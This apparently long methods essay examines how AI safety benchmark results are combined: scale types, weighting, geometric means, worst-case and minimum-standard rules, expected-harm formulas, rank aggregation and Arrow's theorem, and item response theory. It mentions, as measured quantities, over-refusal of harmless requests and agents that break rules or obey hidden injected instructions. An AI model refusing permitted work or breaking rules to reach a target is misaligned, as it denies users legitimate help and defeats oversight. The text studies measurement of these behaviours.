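The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts them by which changes to their numbers preserve what the numbers represent. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only an order, so its numbers can be replaced by any others that keep that order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so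 only the unit can change.

The type of scale determines which conclusions make sense. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. "Today is hotter than yesterday" passes this test, but "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails, because 80°F is twice 40°F while the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4. Comparing two means is meaningful on an interval or ratio scale, but not on an ordinal one.

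A judge's score from 1 to 5 is usually ordinal. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of ten responses from each of two models, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely dangerous). The first model gets nine 1s and one 5, for a mean of 1.4. The second gets four 1s and six 2s, for a mean of 1.6, so the first looks slightly safer. If we number the same five levels 0, 1, 3, 10 and 100 instead, their order doesn't change, but the means become 10 and 0.6, and the second model looks much safer.

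The medians don't have this problem, since the first model has the lower median under both numberings. But that is only because the median ignores its one extremely dangerous response. Roberts and colleagues therefore distinguish meaningful conclusions from useful ones. Reporting the share of responses at level 4 or above works better here. That share is 10% for the first model and zero for the second, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels.

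Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the rule against averaging ordinal data. Stevens wrote that such means are improper in the strictest sense, but accepted that they often lead to fruitful results. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics for human-computer interaction research, researchers still disagree about averages of several rating questions, but most agree that a single rating question should not be analysed as if its steps were equal. A judge's one rating per response is closer to the single-question case.

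*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on the statistics of language model evaluations, uses an ordered logistic model for such ratings. The model assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each rating and that the judge moves up a level each time this quantity passes a cut-off. The cut-offs can be unevenly spaced, so the analyst doesn't have to assume equal steps between ratings. But their spacing reflects how often the judge uses each level, and the analyst can't tell from the ratings alone how much more damage a 5 represents than a 4.

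Severity ratings raise the same problem. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a security benchmark for agents that write and run code, gives a successful attack 3 points, a failed attempt 1 point and a safe rejection 0. Averaging these points would make three failed attempts as bad as one successful attack. The paper avoids this by reporting the shares of successful attacks and rejections.

Refusal rates can be compared as ratios because they come from counting, which Stevens treated as a ratio scale. A model that helps with 2% of harmful requests does so half as often as one that helps with 4%. But this is a ratio of responses, not necessarily of harm, so the percentage may be only an ordinal measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about toxicity scores, since halving a score doesn't necessarily halve the harm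 that users experience.

### Choosing a common unit

A plain average of the columns in the invented table assumes that one percentage point is worth the same in each, which doesn't follow from their all being percentages. Suppose the evaluator counted agent misconduct per batch of ten runs instead of per run, which would multiply that column's figures by ten. The mean failure figure would rise from 14.0 to 36.5 for A, from 11.25 to 29.25 for B and from 12.0 to 14.25 for C. C would then have the lowest mean instead of B, although no model had behaved differently.

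Under Roberts and colleagues' definition, a statement that involves several scales must still hold after any permissible change to each scale separately. A comparison of plain averages doesn't meet this requirement, so the evaluator needs a reason for the choice of units, such as an estimand that counts each request and each agent run as one interaction.

Another approach is to rescale each column so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. This gives B an average of 51.2, with A and C both on 50. If we add a weak model D, which scores 85, 85, 80 and 39 on the four tests, it comes last. But its low agent score makes the other three models' rescaled agent scores nearly equal. A's average rises to 71.3 and B's to 67.7, so A overtakes B. Fixed endpoints, as in the Libra formula, prevent this.

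Air quality agencies faced a harder version of the problem, because they measure pollutants in different units and a gram of one can be far more harmful than a gram of another. The US Air Quality Index (AQI), which Roberts and colleagues use as a case study, ties its scale to health effects. Ozone at 0.055 parts per million and carbon monoxide at 4.5 both become 51, the bottom of the "moderate" band. Ozone at 0.070 and carbon monoxide at 9.4 both become 100, the top of the band. The index interpolates between these points.

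A safety leaderboard's designers could do the same by deciding, for example, that helping with 1% of weapons requests is as serious as refusing 30% of harmless ones. Readers could at least criticize these anchors. Evidence for them would be harder to find than it is for the environmental agency, which can draw on research into what each pollutant does to people's health.

### What ratios of failure rates reward

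An evaluator who doesn't trust the units can use a geometric mean, which multiplies a model's four failure rates and takes the fourth root:

(f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄)^(1/4).

Multiplying a column by ten raises every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the invented table, C has the lowest geometric mean (6.8%), followed by A (7.5%) and B (11.0%), which moves B from first on the plain average to last.

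B drops because the geometric mean depends on ratios, which favors near-perfect results. C fails in 1% of agent runs and on 20% of the first set of harmful requests. Halving either rate would lower its geometric mean from 6.8% to 5.8%, but halving the agent rate prevents one failure in 200 runs, while halving the harmful-request rate prevents 20 in 200 requests. A developer who wanted to move up this ranking would work on whichever task was easiest to perfect, even if the model was already good at it.

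Very low rates are also hard to measure. If the agent test had 200 runs, C's 1% represents two failures. A third failure would raise C's geometric mean to 7.6% and put it behind A. With no failures, C's geometric mean would be zero, a perfect score, even though C helps with a fifth of harmful requests.

With a geometric mean, the ranking also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes, whereas a plain average gives the same ranking either way. The geometric means of the pass rates are 88.7 for B, 87.5 for C and 84.4 for A, the same order as the plain average. Unevenness lowers the geometric mean of both failure and pass rates, but near-perfect scores matter most when counting failures and very low scores matter most when counting successes.

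Ratios suit some safety questions. If a single failure would be a disaster, what matters is how long a system runs before it fails, and halving a 1% failure rate moves the average first failure from run 100 to run 200. But this argument applies within one task. A system that works on several tasks will probably fail first on the task with the highest failure rate, and in a geometric mean, excellent results on other tasks can offset that high rate. A geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for a combined safety score, unless the evaluator has no defensible way to compare the units.

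### Counting items or counting tests

Benchmarks differ in size, so the evaluator also has to choose between pooling all the items and giving each test equal weight. Suppose one test has 900 harmful requests and another has 100 harmless ones, and Model A passes 98% of the first and 60% of the second. Its score is 94.2% if the items are pooled and 79% if the two tests are weighted equally.

| Model | Pooled, 900 harmful and 100 harmless | Equal weight per test | Pooled, 100 harmful and 900 harmless |
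|---|---|---|---|
| A | **94.2** | 79.0 | 63.8 |
| B | 89.5 | **87.5** | 85.5 |
| C | 81.5 | **87.5** | **93.5** |

If the two tests swapped sizes, the pooled ranking would reverse. Pooling is right when each test's share of the items matches its share of the situations that the estimand describes, since each item then represents the same amount of use. More often, the number of items in a test reflects how easy they were to write or collect. Weighting the tests equally removes the effect of test size, but the evaluator then has to defend treating them as equally important.

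Ba and colleagues pool results by dividing the total number of successful attacks across scenarios by the total number of tests, so scenarios with more tests count for more. They argue that this reflects true performance in the population, but that would follow only if the tests occurred in the same proportions as real attacks. In their own benchmark, pooling gives a model the same average for one type of attack as weighting the scenarios equally would, because each of the 25 scenarios has 30 tests.

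*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for agents, sets weights at two levels. It first gives the agent up to three scores between 0 and 1 on each task, for preventing the harmful outcome, recognising the danger, and still completing the user's legitimate work. The weights depend on the type of task.

| Type of task | Harm prevented | Danger recognised | Legitimate work completed |
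|---|---|---|---|
| User gives malicious instructions | 0.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Hidden instructions, contaminated memory or a compromised tool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary request with no attacker | 1.0 | none | none |

At the second level, the overall score is the plain mean of five averages, one for the tasks in each risk source. The basic set has 181 tasks with hidden instructions but only 55 with no attacker, so each no-attacker task affects the overall score about three times as much as each hidden-instruction task.

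Li, Wang and colleagues give prevention the largest weight because it shows directly whether harm occurred. This is a good reason to make it the largest, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be 0.6 rather than 0.8. At 0.6, an agent that prevents the harm in a task always scores at least 0.6, and one that allows it in full scores at most 0.4. The other marks can't reverse that order on a single task, but they can when scores are averaged across many tasks. An agent that recognises every danger and finishes all its work, but allows serious harm in a third of tasks, averages 0.80. One that never allows harm but averages 0.5 for recognition and 0.4 for legitimate work gets 0.78.

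### When one result may offset another

These two agents are an example of compensation, in which a good result on one task offsets a bad result on another. Every weighted average with more than one positive weight allows this, and the weights determine how large the good result must be. In the plain average of the invented table, harmful requests carry half the weight and harmless requests a quarter, so a model can make up for helping with one more harmful request in every hundred by answering two more harmless ones in every hundred. Few people would accept that trade if the harmful requests concerned weapons.

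Some compensation between tests is reasonable. Refusing to answer a question about the right dose of a drug can also cause harm, so an evaluator might accept a few more mildly offensive jokes in return for many more useful medical answers. But an evaluator who let polite answers offset help with a weapon would have to say how many of them make up for one set of instructions. If no number would be enough, an average is the wrong rule. The evaluator could give the weapons test more than 99% of the weight, so that a 100-point gain on every other test couldn't offset a one-point loss there, but then the other tests would barely affect the score.

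If a good result on one kind of test is allowed to make up for a bad result on another, the evaluator should check how much the ranking depends on the weights. After the near copies in the invented table are merged, harmful requests can be given a weight w, with the rest split equally between harmless requests and agent runs. C then comes first if w is below 0.46, B if it is between 0.46 and 0.63, and A if it is higher. If the evaluator treats every possible division of weight between the three kinds of test as equally likely, C comes first in about 70% of cases, A in 18% and B in 12%. B's first place in the plain average therefore depends on a fairly narrow range of weights. C's larger share doesn't show that it is the safest, since some of the divisions give harmful requests almost no weight.

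Pollution indices show how much weights can matter. Roberts and colleagues describe an early index that added up the mass of all pollutants. By that measure, carbon monoxide made up more than half of US air pollution. A later index, Pindex, divided each pollutant's mass by the level at which harmful effects were thought to begin. That level was 7,800 units for carbon monoxide and 330 for nitrogen dioxide, so a unit of nitrogen dioxide counted about 24 times as much as a unit of carbon monoxide. Under Pindex, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

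Pindex was still a weighted sum, with the usual weaknesses. Five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels scored the same as one pollutant at 100%, although only the second case was known to be damaging. It also ignored interactions, such as sulphur dioxide doing more harm when there are particles in the air. The weights varied between studies, partly because official limits covered different lengths of time and researchers disagreed about how to convert them. A safety score that adds up separate tests could also miss interactions, such as the added risk when an easily deceived agent has access to a user's bank account.

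The AQI uses a worst-case rule: it reports only the highest of the pollutants' values. In the invented table, the same rule would give each model its lowest score, which is 85 for B, 78 for C and 60 for A. The rule suits questions about attackers, who need only one weak point. But A's 60 is for refusing harmless requests, a weakness attackers can't exploit. Without that column, the lowest scores are 90 for A, 88 for B and 78 for C, and A moves from last to first.

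Roberts and colleagues show how the rule can fail. One policy is expected to produce values of 25, 25, 301, 25 and 25 for the five pollutants, while another gives 300 for all five. The AQI ranks the first as worse because 301 counts as "hazardous" and 300 only as "very unhealthy". But measurement error could explain the one-point difference, and the first policy leaves four pollutants at good levels, with an average of about 80 compared with 300 for the second.

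On a leaderboard, a worst-case rule also penalizes models evaluated on more tests. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 90% on every test and each test has 200 items. By chance alone, its lowest score will average about 88% over four tests and about 86% over sixteen. A fair comparison would need to use the same tests for every model and adjust for this effect.

Under a minimum standard, a model must reach a set level on each test, and its other results can't make up for falling short. Safety Integrity Levels in industrial safety engineering work this way. They set target probabilities of dangerous failure for a system. If the standards in the worked example were 85% for both tests of harmful requests, 80% for harmless requests and 90% for agent runs, B would pass all four tests, A would fail on harmless requests and C would fail on harmful ones.

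| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the four tests | 86.0 | **88.75** | 88.0 |
| Geometric mean of failure rates (lower is better) | 7.5 | 11.0 | **6.8** |
| Worst score | 60 | **85** | 78 |
| Worst score without harmless requests | **90** | 88 | 78 |
| Minimum standards | fails | **passes** | fails |

Standards suit decisions with two outcomes, such as whether to release a model, and they make the value judgement visible, because someone has to state what is acceptable. However, a small difference in score can change the result, as with FAR.AI's threshold for universal attacks. The evaluator also has to decide whether only the score must be above the standard or its whole confidence interval must be. B scored 88 on the second test of harmful requests, but with 200 items its 95% confidence interval starts at about 83.5, so with a standard of 85% it passes under the first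 rule and fails under the second. To pass under the second rule with the same pass rate, it would need about 450 items.

An evaluator can also use these rules in sequence, first applying minimum standards for the most serious harms and then ranking the models that pass by their average score. The average would include only tests whose results can reasonably offset one another.

### Severity times likelihood

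Risk engineers combine different harms by multiplying each one's likelihood by its severity. Yu and colleagues propose doing the same with safety benchmarks. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 relied on the developers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. These counts are approximate because the team coded the benchmarks by hand.

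Their formula for expected harm has three factors:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

The failure rate comes from the benchmark. Prevalence is how often the situation arises in use, so failure rate and prevalence together give the likelihood of a failure in use. Severity is the damage each failure does.

Weighting by prevalence alone can change how risks compare. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism, giving failure rates of 17.4% and 15.3%. Yu and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often each subject came up in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where the figures were 5.93% and 0.79%. The estimated frequency of failures was then about 1.03% for sexual content, more than eight times the 0.12% for violence. WildChat's users may not be typical, so the exact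 ratio is uncertain.

The weights given to the severity of different failures can reverse a ranking. In the service described earlier, 1% of interactions are harmful requests, 89% are harmless requests and 10% are agent runs. The table below shows the expected failures per 100,000 interactions, using the average of the two tests of harmful requests. A needless refusal counts as one unit of harm and a run with misconduct as 100. The last two columns give the total harm if helping with a harmful request counts as 100 units or as 1,000.

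| Model | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | Runs with misconduct | Total harm at 100 units | Total harm at 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35,600 | 1,000 | 138,600 | **165,600** |
| B | 110 | 13,350 | 800 | 104,350 | 203,350 |
| C | 210 | 4,450 | 100 | **35,450** | 224,450 |

At 100 units, C does the least harm and A the most. At 1,000 units, A does the least and C the most. They do equal harm at about 670 units, and it would be hard to argue from evidence that the right number is 500 rather than 900. Still, the evaluator has to state the number with this method, whereas in an average of test scores it is hidden in the weights.

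Ordinal severity levels can't go directly into the formula. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues started with a clinical scale from 0 to 3 and asked experts what value to give each level. They used 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as level 1 instead of three times. The new values can be multiplied, but the result depends on which experts the researchers ask.

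A copyright example shows how hard it is to obtain the numbers. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly legal cost to a chatbot service with about 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries. GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright requests under attack. About 1% of real conversations contained known jailbreak patterns, but there was no reliable figure for how many of those concerned copyright, so the researchers used the full 1%. They estimated a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a claim by comparing 3,944 federal lawsuits a year with roughly two million takedown notices. Typical damages were $31,591, which made the estimated cost on the order of $10,000 a year. Damages within two standard deviations of the typical figure, on a logarithmic scale, ranged from $345 to $2.9 million, so with the other factors unchanged, the yearly cost could be anywhere from about $150 to more than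 $1 million.

The failure rate can be just as uncertain for the gravest harms, because good models rarely fail those tests. If a model passes all 200 items on a weapons test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Multiplying the range from 0 to 1.5% by a very large severity could make it outweigh everything else in the score.

Weighting by prevalence can also make a comparison of models mostly reflect their popularity. In the mental health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the use and Claude 3%. This figure could help a health agency decide which company to approach first, but a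 school choosing between the two models should assume equal use.

Some researchers reject the whole approach. Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's argument that multiplying probabilities suits random component failures, whereas AI failures often emerge from interactions between people, organisations and software. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins. By that standard, C's roughly fourfold advantage over A at 100 units deserves some attention, but A's advantage at 1,000 units is less than a factor of 1.4, which is much too small to decide which model is safer.

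## Ranking models without averaging their scores

Most of the rules in the previous section require comparing a point on one test with a point on another. An evaluator can avoid this by ranking the models on each test and combining the ranks. Counting agent misconduct per ten runs instead of per run changes every number in that column of the invented table, but C still ranks first and A last. Ranking also lets an evaluator combine a percentage with a price in dollars or a judge's rating from 1 to 5.

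A leaderboard of this kind resembles an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many individual preferences into one decision. It dates from the eighteenth century, and researchers now apply its results to benchmarks.

### Three ways to count the votes

Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it does better on more of the tests. Average rank is the mean of a model's positions across the tests, so a lower figure is better. The Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives the same order as average rank. It awards m − 1 points to the first of m models on each test, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero. Mean win rate is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tests, that it wins. If no models tie on any test, a model with average rank r has

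mean win rate = (m − r) / (m − 1),

so mean win rate also gives the same order as average rank.

In the invented table, the three models tie under all three rules. A comes first on both tests of harmful requests and last on the other two, C does the opposite, and B is always second. Each model has an average rank of 2.0 and a win rate of 50%, and in every pair, each model beats the other on two of the four tests.

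The tie depends on the list of tests. If the near copies count as one test, C leads with an average rank of 1.67, followed by B with 2.0 and A with 2.33. If the evaluator drops the harmless requests instead, A leads with 1.67 and C is last with 2.33. The plain averages gave the same winners in both cases. Ranking therefore solves the problem of differing units, but the result still depends on how the tests are weighted. *Metritocracy*, by Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, shows how to pick a small set of tests whose rankings represent those of a larger set, but a faithful selection would also preserve any imbalance in the larger set.

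Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. B's two-point lead over A on agent runs counts as much as its 25-point lead on harmless requests. If each model had 200 agent runs, the two-point lead would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, and a second test would reverse it roughly a quarter of the time. After a reversal, A would come first with an average rank of 1.75 and B last with 2.25.

### How a weaker model can change the order

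We now replace the weak model D from the previous section with one that scores 85, 80, 50 and 80. The new model does worse than A and B on every test.

| Model | Harmful requests 1 | Harmful requests 2 | Harmless requests | Agent runs | Average rank without D | Average rank with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
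| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | 3.5 |

C falls behind A and B, although none of the three has changed its behaviour. D does better than C on both tests of harmful requests, so C drops a place on each, while A and B drop none. C's scores already showed how poor it is at refusing harmful requests, so losing to a weak model adds no new evidence of that. A different weak model could have pushed A down instead. A developer could even submit weak models designed to beat a rival on its worst tests.

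Stanford's HELM project, which also produced HELM Safety, first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) reports that HELM's 2025 capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

Their own results give a reason to keep win rates. They calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to the top, assuming the model then scored perfectly on each one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median model needed 16 subjects under a plain average and 44.5 under mean win rate. On 24 reasoning tasks, it needed 13 and 22 tasks respectively. A perfect score can raise a model's average a lot, but under win rates it counts only as beating every other model on that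 one test. Win rates may have less of an advantage for safety tests on which most models score between 97 and 99, because a two-point gain could then take a model from last place to first.

### Cyclic rankings

Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because the comparison between A and C uses only their own results. But it can produce a cyclic ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the near copies count as one test, and B answers more harmless requests than before but misbehaves in more agent runs:

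| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Agent runs without misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 89 | 98 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 95 | 99 |

A beats B on harmful requests and agent runs. B beats C on harmful and harmless requests, and C beats A on harmless requests and agent runs. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, another one beats it on two tests out of three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Adding more items wouldn't necessarily remove the cycle, because it can occur even if every score is exact. Average rank hides it by giving all three models 2.0. (Model judges that compare responses in pairs can produce cycles too, for different reasons.)

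### What Arrow's theorem proves

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. Applied to a leaderboard with at least two tests and three models, his theorem concerns five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a single ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If every test puts one model above another, the combined ranking does too.
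- The combined order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single test always determines the combined order regardless of the others.

No rule that uses only rankings can meet all five. Average rank and mean win rate violate independence, as shown when adding D lowered C's position, and pairwise majority sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

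The theorem concerns how a rule behaves across all possible results. It doesn't show that any particular leaderboard contains a cycle or that a new model will change its order, or how often either happens. It also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad. If the tests tend to produce certain patterns of rankings, the first condition is stricter than an evaluator needs, and pairwise majority may meet the other four on the results that occur.

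Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because they use more information than the rankings. Adding D leaves the averages of A, B and C unchanged, and sorting models by their averages can't create a cycle. But the order of two models then depends on how far apart they are on each test. If B's score on the first test fell from 90 to 81, every test would still rank the three models as before, but B's plain average would drop from 88.75 to 86.5, below C's. That change in order is reasonable only if a point means the same on every test, an assumption that using ranks was supposed to avoid. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that a test with an unusually wide spread of scores can dominate an average, much like a dictator in Arrow's sense.

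### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much real leaderboards suffer from these problems. They define the diversity of a set of n tests and m models as

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Diversity is 0 if all the tests rank the models identically and close to 1 if their rankings are unrelated. The invented table has a diversity of 1 because all three rank totals are 8. With D included, the totals are 8, 8, 10 and 14, so S is 24 and diversity falls to 0.7. Diversity therefore depends on which models are included as well as on the tests.

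Zhang and Hardt's second measure, sensitivity, is the most that a supposedly irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. For leaderboards that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test but should not change their order. They then used a computer to search for the mixture of correct and random answers that would alter the final ranking most. For leaderboards that use win rates, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would reorder them most.

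They applied these measures to seven score-based and eleven rank-based leaderboards. The more diverse leaderboards were also more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the score-based leaderboards and 0.61 for the rank-based ones. The search could reverse 12% of pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. In more than half of the rank-based leaderboards, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the top group's ranking.

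The score-based result is less alarming than it sounds, because shrinking the gaps on one test affects the ranking in the same way as lowering its weight, and the search could cut a test to 1% of its original weight or less. That change is not irrelevant if the weights come from an estimand. The trade-off is also partly built in, since no choice of weights can reorder models that every test ranks in the same order. But the Open LLM Leaderboard remained unstable under milder changes. Even when every test kept at least half of its original answers, one model could still move 45% of the length of the ranking.

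### When majority gives a consistent ranking

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for conditions under which pairwise majority works. It used HELM's MMLU results and treated criteria such as accuracy, response time and response length as the voters, rather than separate tests. In formal logic, the majorities formed a cycle, with GPT-4 beating Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beating GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beating GPT-4 on time and length.

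They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Average rank was also unstable. When they added one more model to the 15 most accurate in each subject, the order of some of the original 15 changed in 44 subjects. In high school world history, adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Any one of three conditions is enough to rule out cycles, though the first two guarantee this only for an odd number of voters:

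- Rankings are single-peaked if the models can stand in a line so that each voter's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top choice. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last. The invented table meets this condition, with B in the middle of a line from cautious A to compliant C. In the cyclic version, each model comes last once.
- Rankings are group-separable if any set of three or more models splits into two groups and every voter places one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
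- Rankings are distance-restricted if any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues checked these conditions in 3,486 settings, each combining three to nine models with three to six criteria. The table shows how often a condition held in all 57 subjects.

| Condition | All 3,486 settings | Only accuracy measures | With time or length |
|---|---|---|---|
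| Single-peaked | 1,426 (40.9%) | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 1,208 (34.7%) | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance-restricted | 461 (13.2%) | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The four accuracy measures are variations on one another, so their agreement isn't surprising. Rankings of only a few models are also often single-peaked by chance. With three models and three criteria, random rankings are single-peaked 77.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% in the MMLU data. With nine models, random rankings are almost never single-peaked, but the real ones were in 22.6% of cases.

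Majority often gives a consistent ranking even when these conditions fail. Across all settings and subjects, it did so in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. This is compatible with the cycles found in 51 subjects, because that search covered every available model and many combinations of criteria, and counted any subject with at least one cycle.

If majority rule produces a cycle, the researchers suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets comparing other machine learning methods. Majority rule gave a full ranking on 40 datasets, an overall winner on another 21 and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

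### The same checks on safety results

MMLU measures capability, and a trade-off between accuracy and speed may not resemble one between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To apply these findings to a safety leaderboard, an evaluator would have to repeat the checks, using each safety test's ranking of the models as a vote. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides a small set of suitable data, with results for 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests compliance with harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target.

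The rankings were no more alike than random ones. Their diversity is about 0.90 on Zhang and Hardt's scale, higher than that of any of the seven score-based leaderboards. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Ties and chance may explain part of the disagreement. Ten models had a failure rate of zero on InjecAgent, and the difference between 4% and 6% on AgentHarm is one task out of 50.

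A rough check using the published failure rates shows that average rank is also unstable in real safety results, at least between models with nearly equal averages. The check covers 11 models and three tests, excluding InjecAgent because of its ties and Llama 4 Maverick because it has no AgentHarm result. If tied models share a rank, GPT-OSS-20B has an average rank of 4.33 and GPT-5.4 has 4.50. Removing Qwen 3.5 35B, which is near the bottom, improves GPT-5.4's average to 4.17 and puts it ahead of GPT-OSS-20B.

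Pairwise majority does better here. It produces no cycles among the 11 models, and GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-20B whether or not Qwen 3.5 35B is present. But three tests with few items are weak evidence. A proper check would use more tests, resample their items, break ties in different ways, and add and remove models. AIMS's *HarmBench* and AIMS's *XSTest*, two pages from a Stanford research group, already provide some of the data for this, with the individual responses of 81 models from HELM Safety. However, two tests can't produce a majority cycle, and the group lists both as saturated, so small differences would decide many of the ranks.

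### Leaving some pairs unordered

Another option is a partial ranking, which puts one model above another only if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. All other pairs stay unordered. In the invented table with D, it ranks only A above D and B above D. The three evaluators who disagreed about the best model would all accept both rankings, and so would anyone who gave every test a positive weight.

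In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) used this method to compare the speed and final performance of algorithms for training neural networks. They made a separate partial ranking for each of eight training problems, then calculated which ranking was most typical of the set and which was most unusual. A safety evaluator could do the same for several kinds of agent work, ranking models on harm prevented and legitimate tasks completed, and see where the models' order differs from the usual one.

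But a partial ranking may order very few pairs of models. In the data from Li, Fung and colleagues, it orders only nine of 55 pairs, and some of those orderings depend on rounding. Once each model in a pair has beaten the other on at least one test, adding tests can never order them, so a broader evaluation tends to leave more pairs unordered.

An evaluator who needs a shortlist can use the strict Pareto frontier, which excludes a model only if some other model does better on every test. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) presents a way to find this frontier from people's preferences between pairs of responses, with fewer comparisons. In the invented table, A, B and C are on the frontier and D is not. In the agent data, eight of the 11 models are on it, including Grok 4.20, which failed on 74% of AgentHarm's tasks and 67% of ODCV-Bench's runs. Grok 4.20 is on the frontier because of its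 low failure rate on AgentDojo, so an evaluator choosing a model to deploy would also need a minimum standard for each test.

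## Testing whether several benchmarks measure one thing

A combined safety score can estimate one underlying property or summarize several different ones. Averaging a patient's temperature readings from three thermometers gives a better estimate of one quantity, because the readings differ only by error. A consumer price index averages the prices of bread, rent and train tickets, which don't measure a common quantity, so statisticians have to decide what to include and how much each price counts. An average of safety tests is like the thermometer average if a single latent trait, meaning an unobserved property inferred from responses to many items, underlies all the results. Otherwise it is like the price index, and whoever combines the results has to choose and defend the weights.

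If the benchmarks measure a single trait, the weights used to combine their scores matter little, and a good result on one test is evidence about tests the model hasn't taken. The weights can decide the ranking if the benchmarks measure several traits, and a model's results on one test may then be no evidence about its results on another. Researchers can check which case applies with two methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes. Item response theory uses responses to individual test items, and factor analysis uses the correlations between tests.

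### Item response theory

A pass rate treats all items alike. Item response theory estimates each model's level of the trait together with two properties of each item. In the two-parameter version,

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around that level.

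Suppose a harmful request disguised as fiction has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. An average model (θ = 0) responds safely 12% of the time, a model at θ = 1 does so 50% of the time, and a model at θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. For a vaguely worded request with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the same three models respond safely 38%, 50% and 62% of the time. The second request barely separates the models, so a safe response to it is only weak evidence of a high θ.

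The statistical information that an item provides about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of a safe response. For a model at θ = 1, the disguised request provides 1 unit and the vague one 0.0625, so it would take sixteen items like the vague request to provide as much information as one like the disguised request. For a model at θ = −1, the disguised request provides only 0.07 units, because the model will almost certainly fail it.

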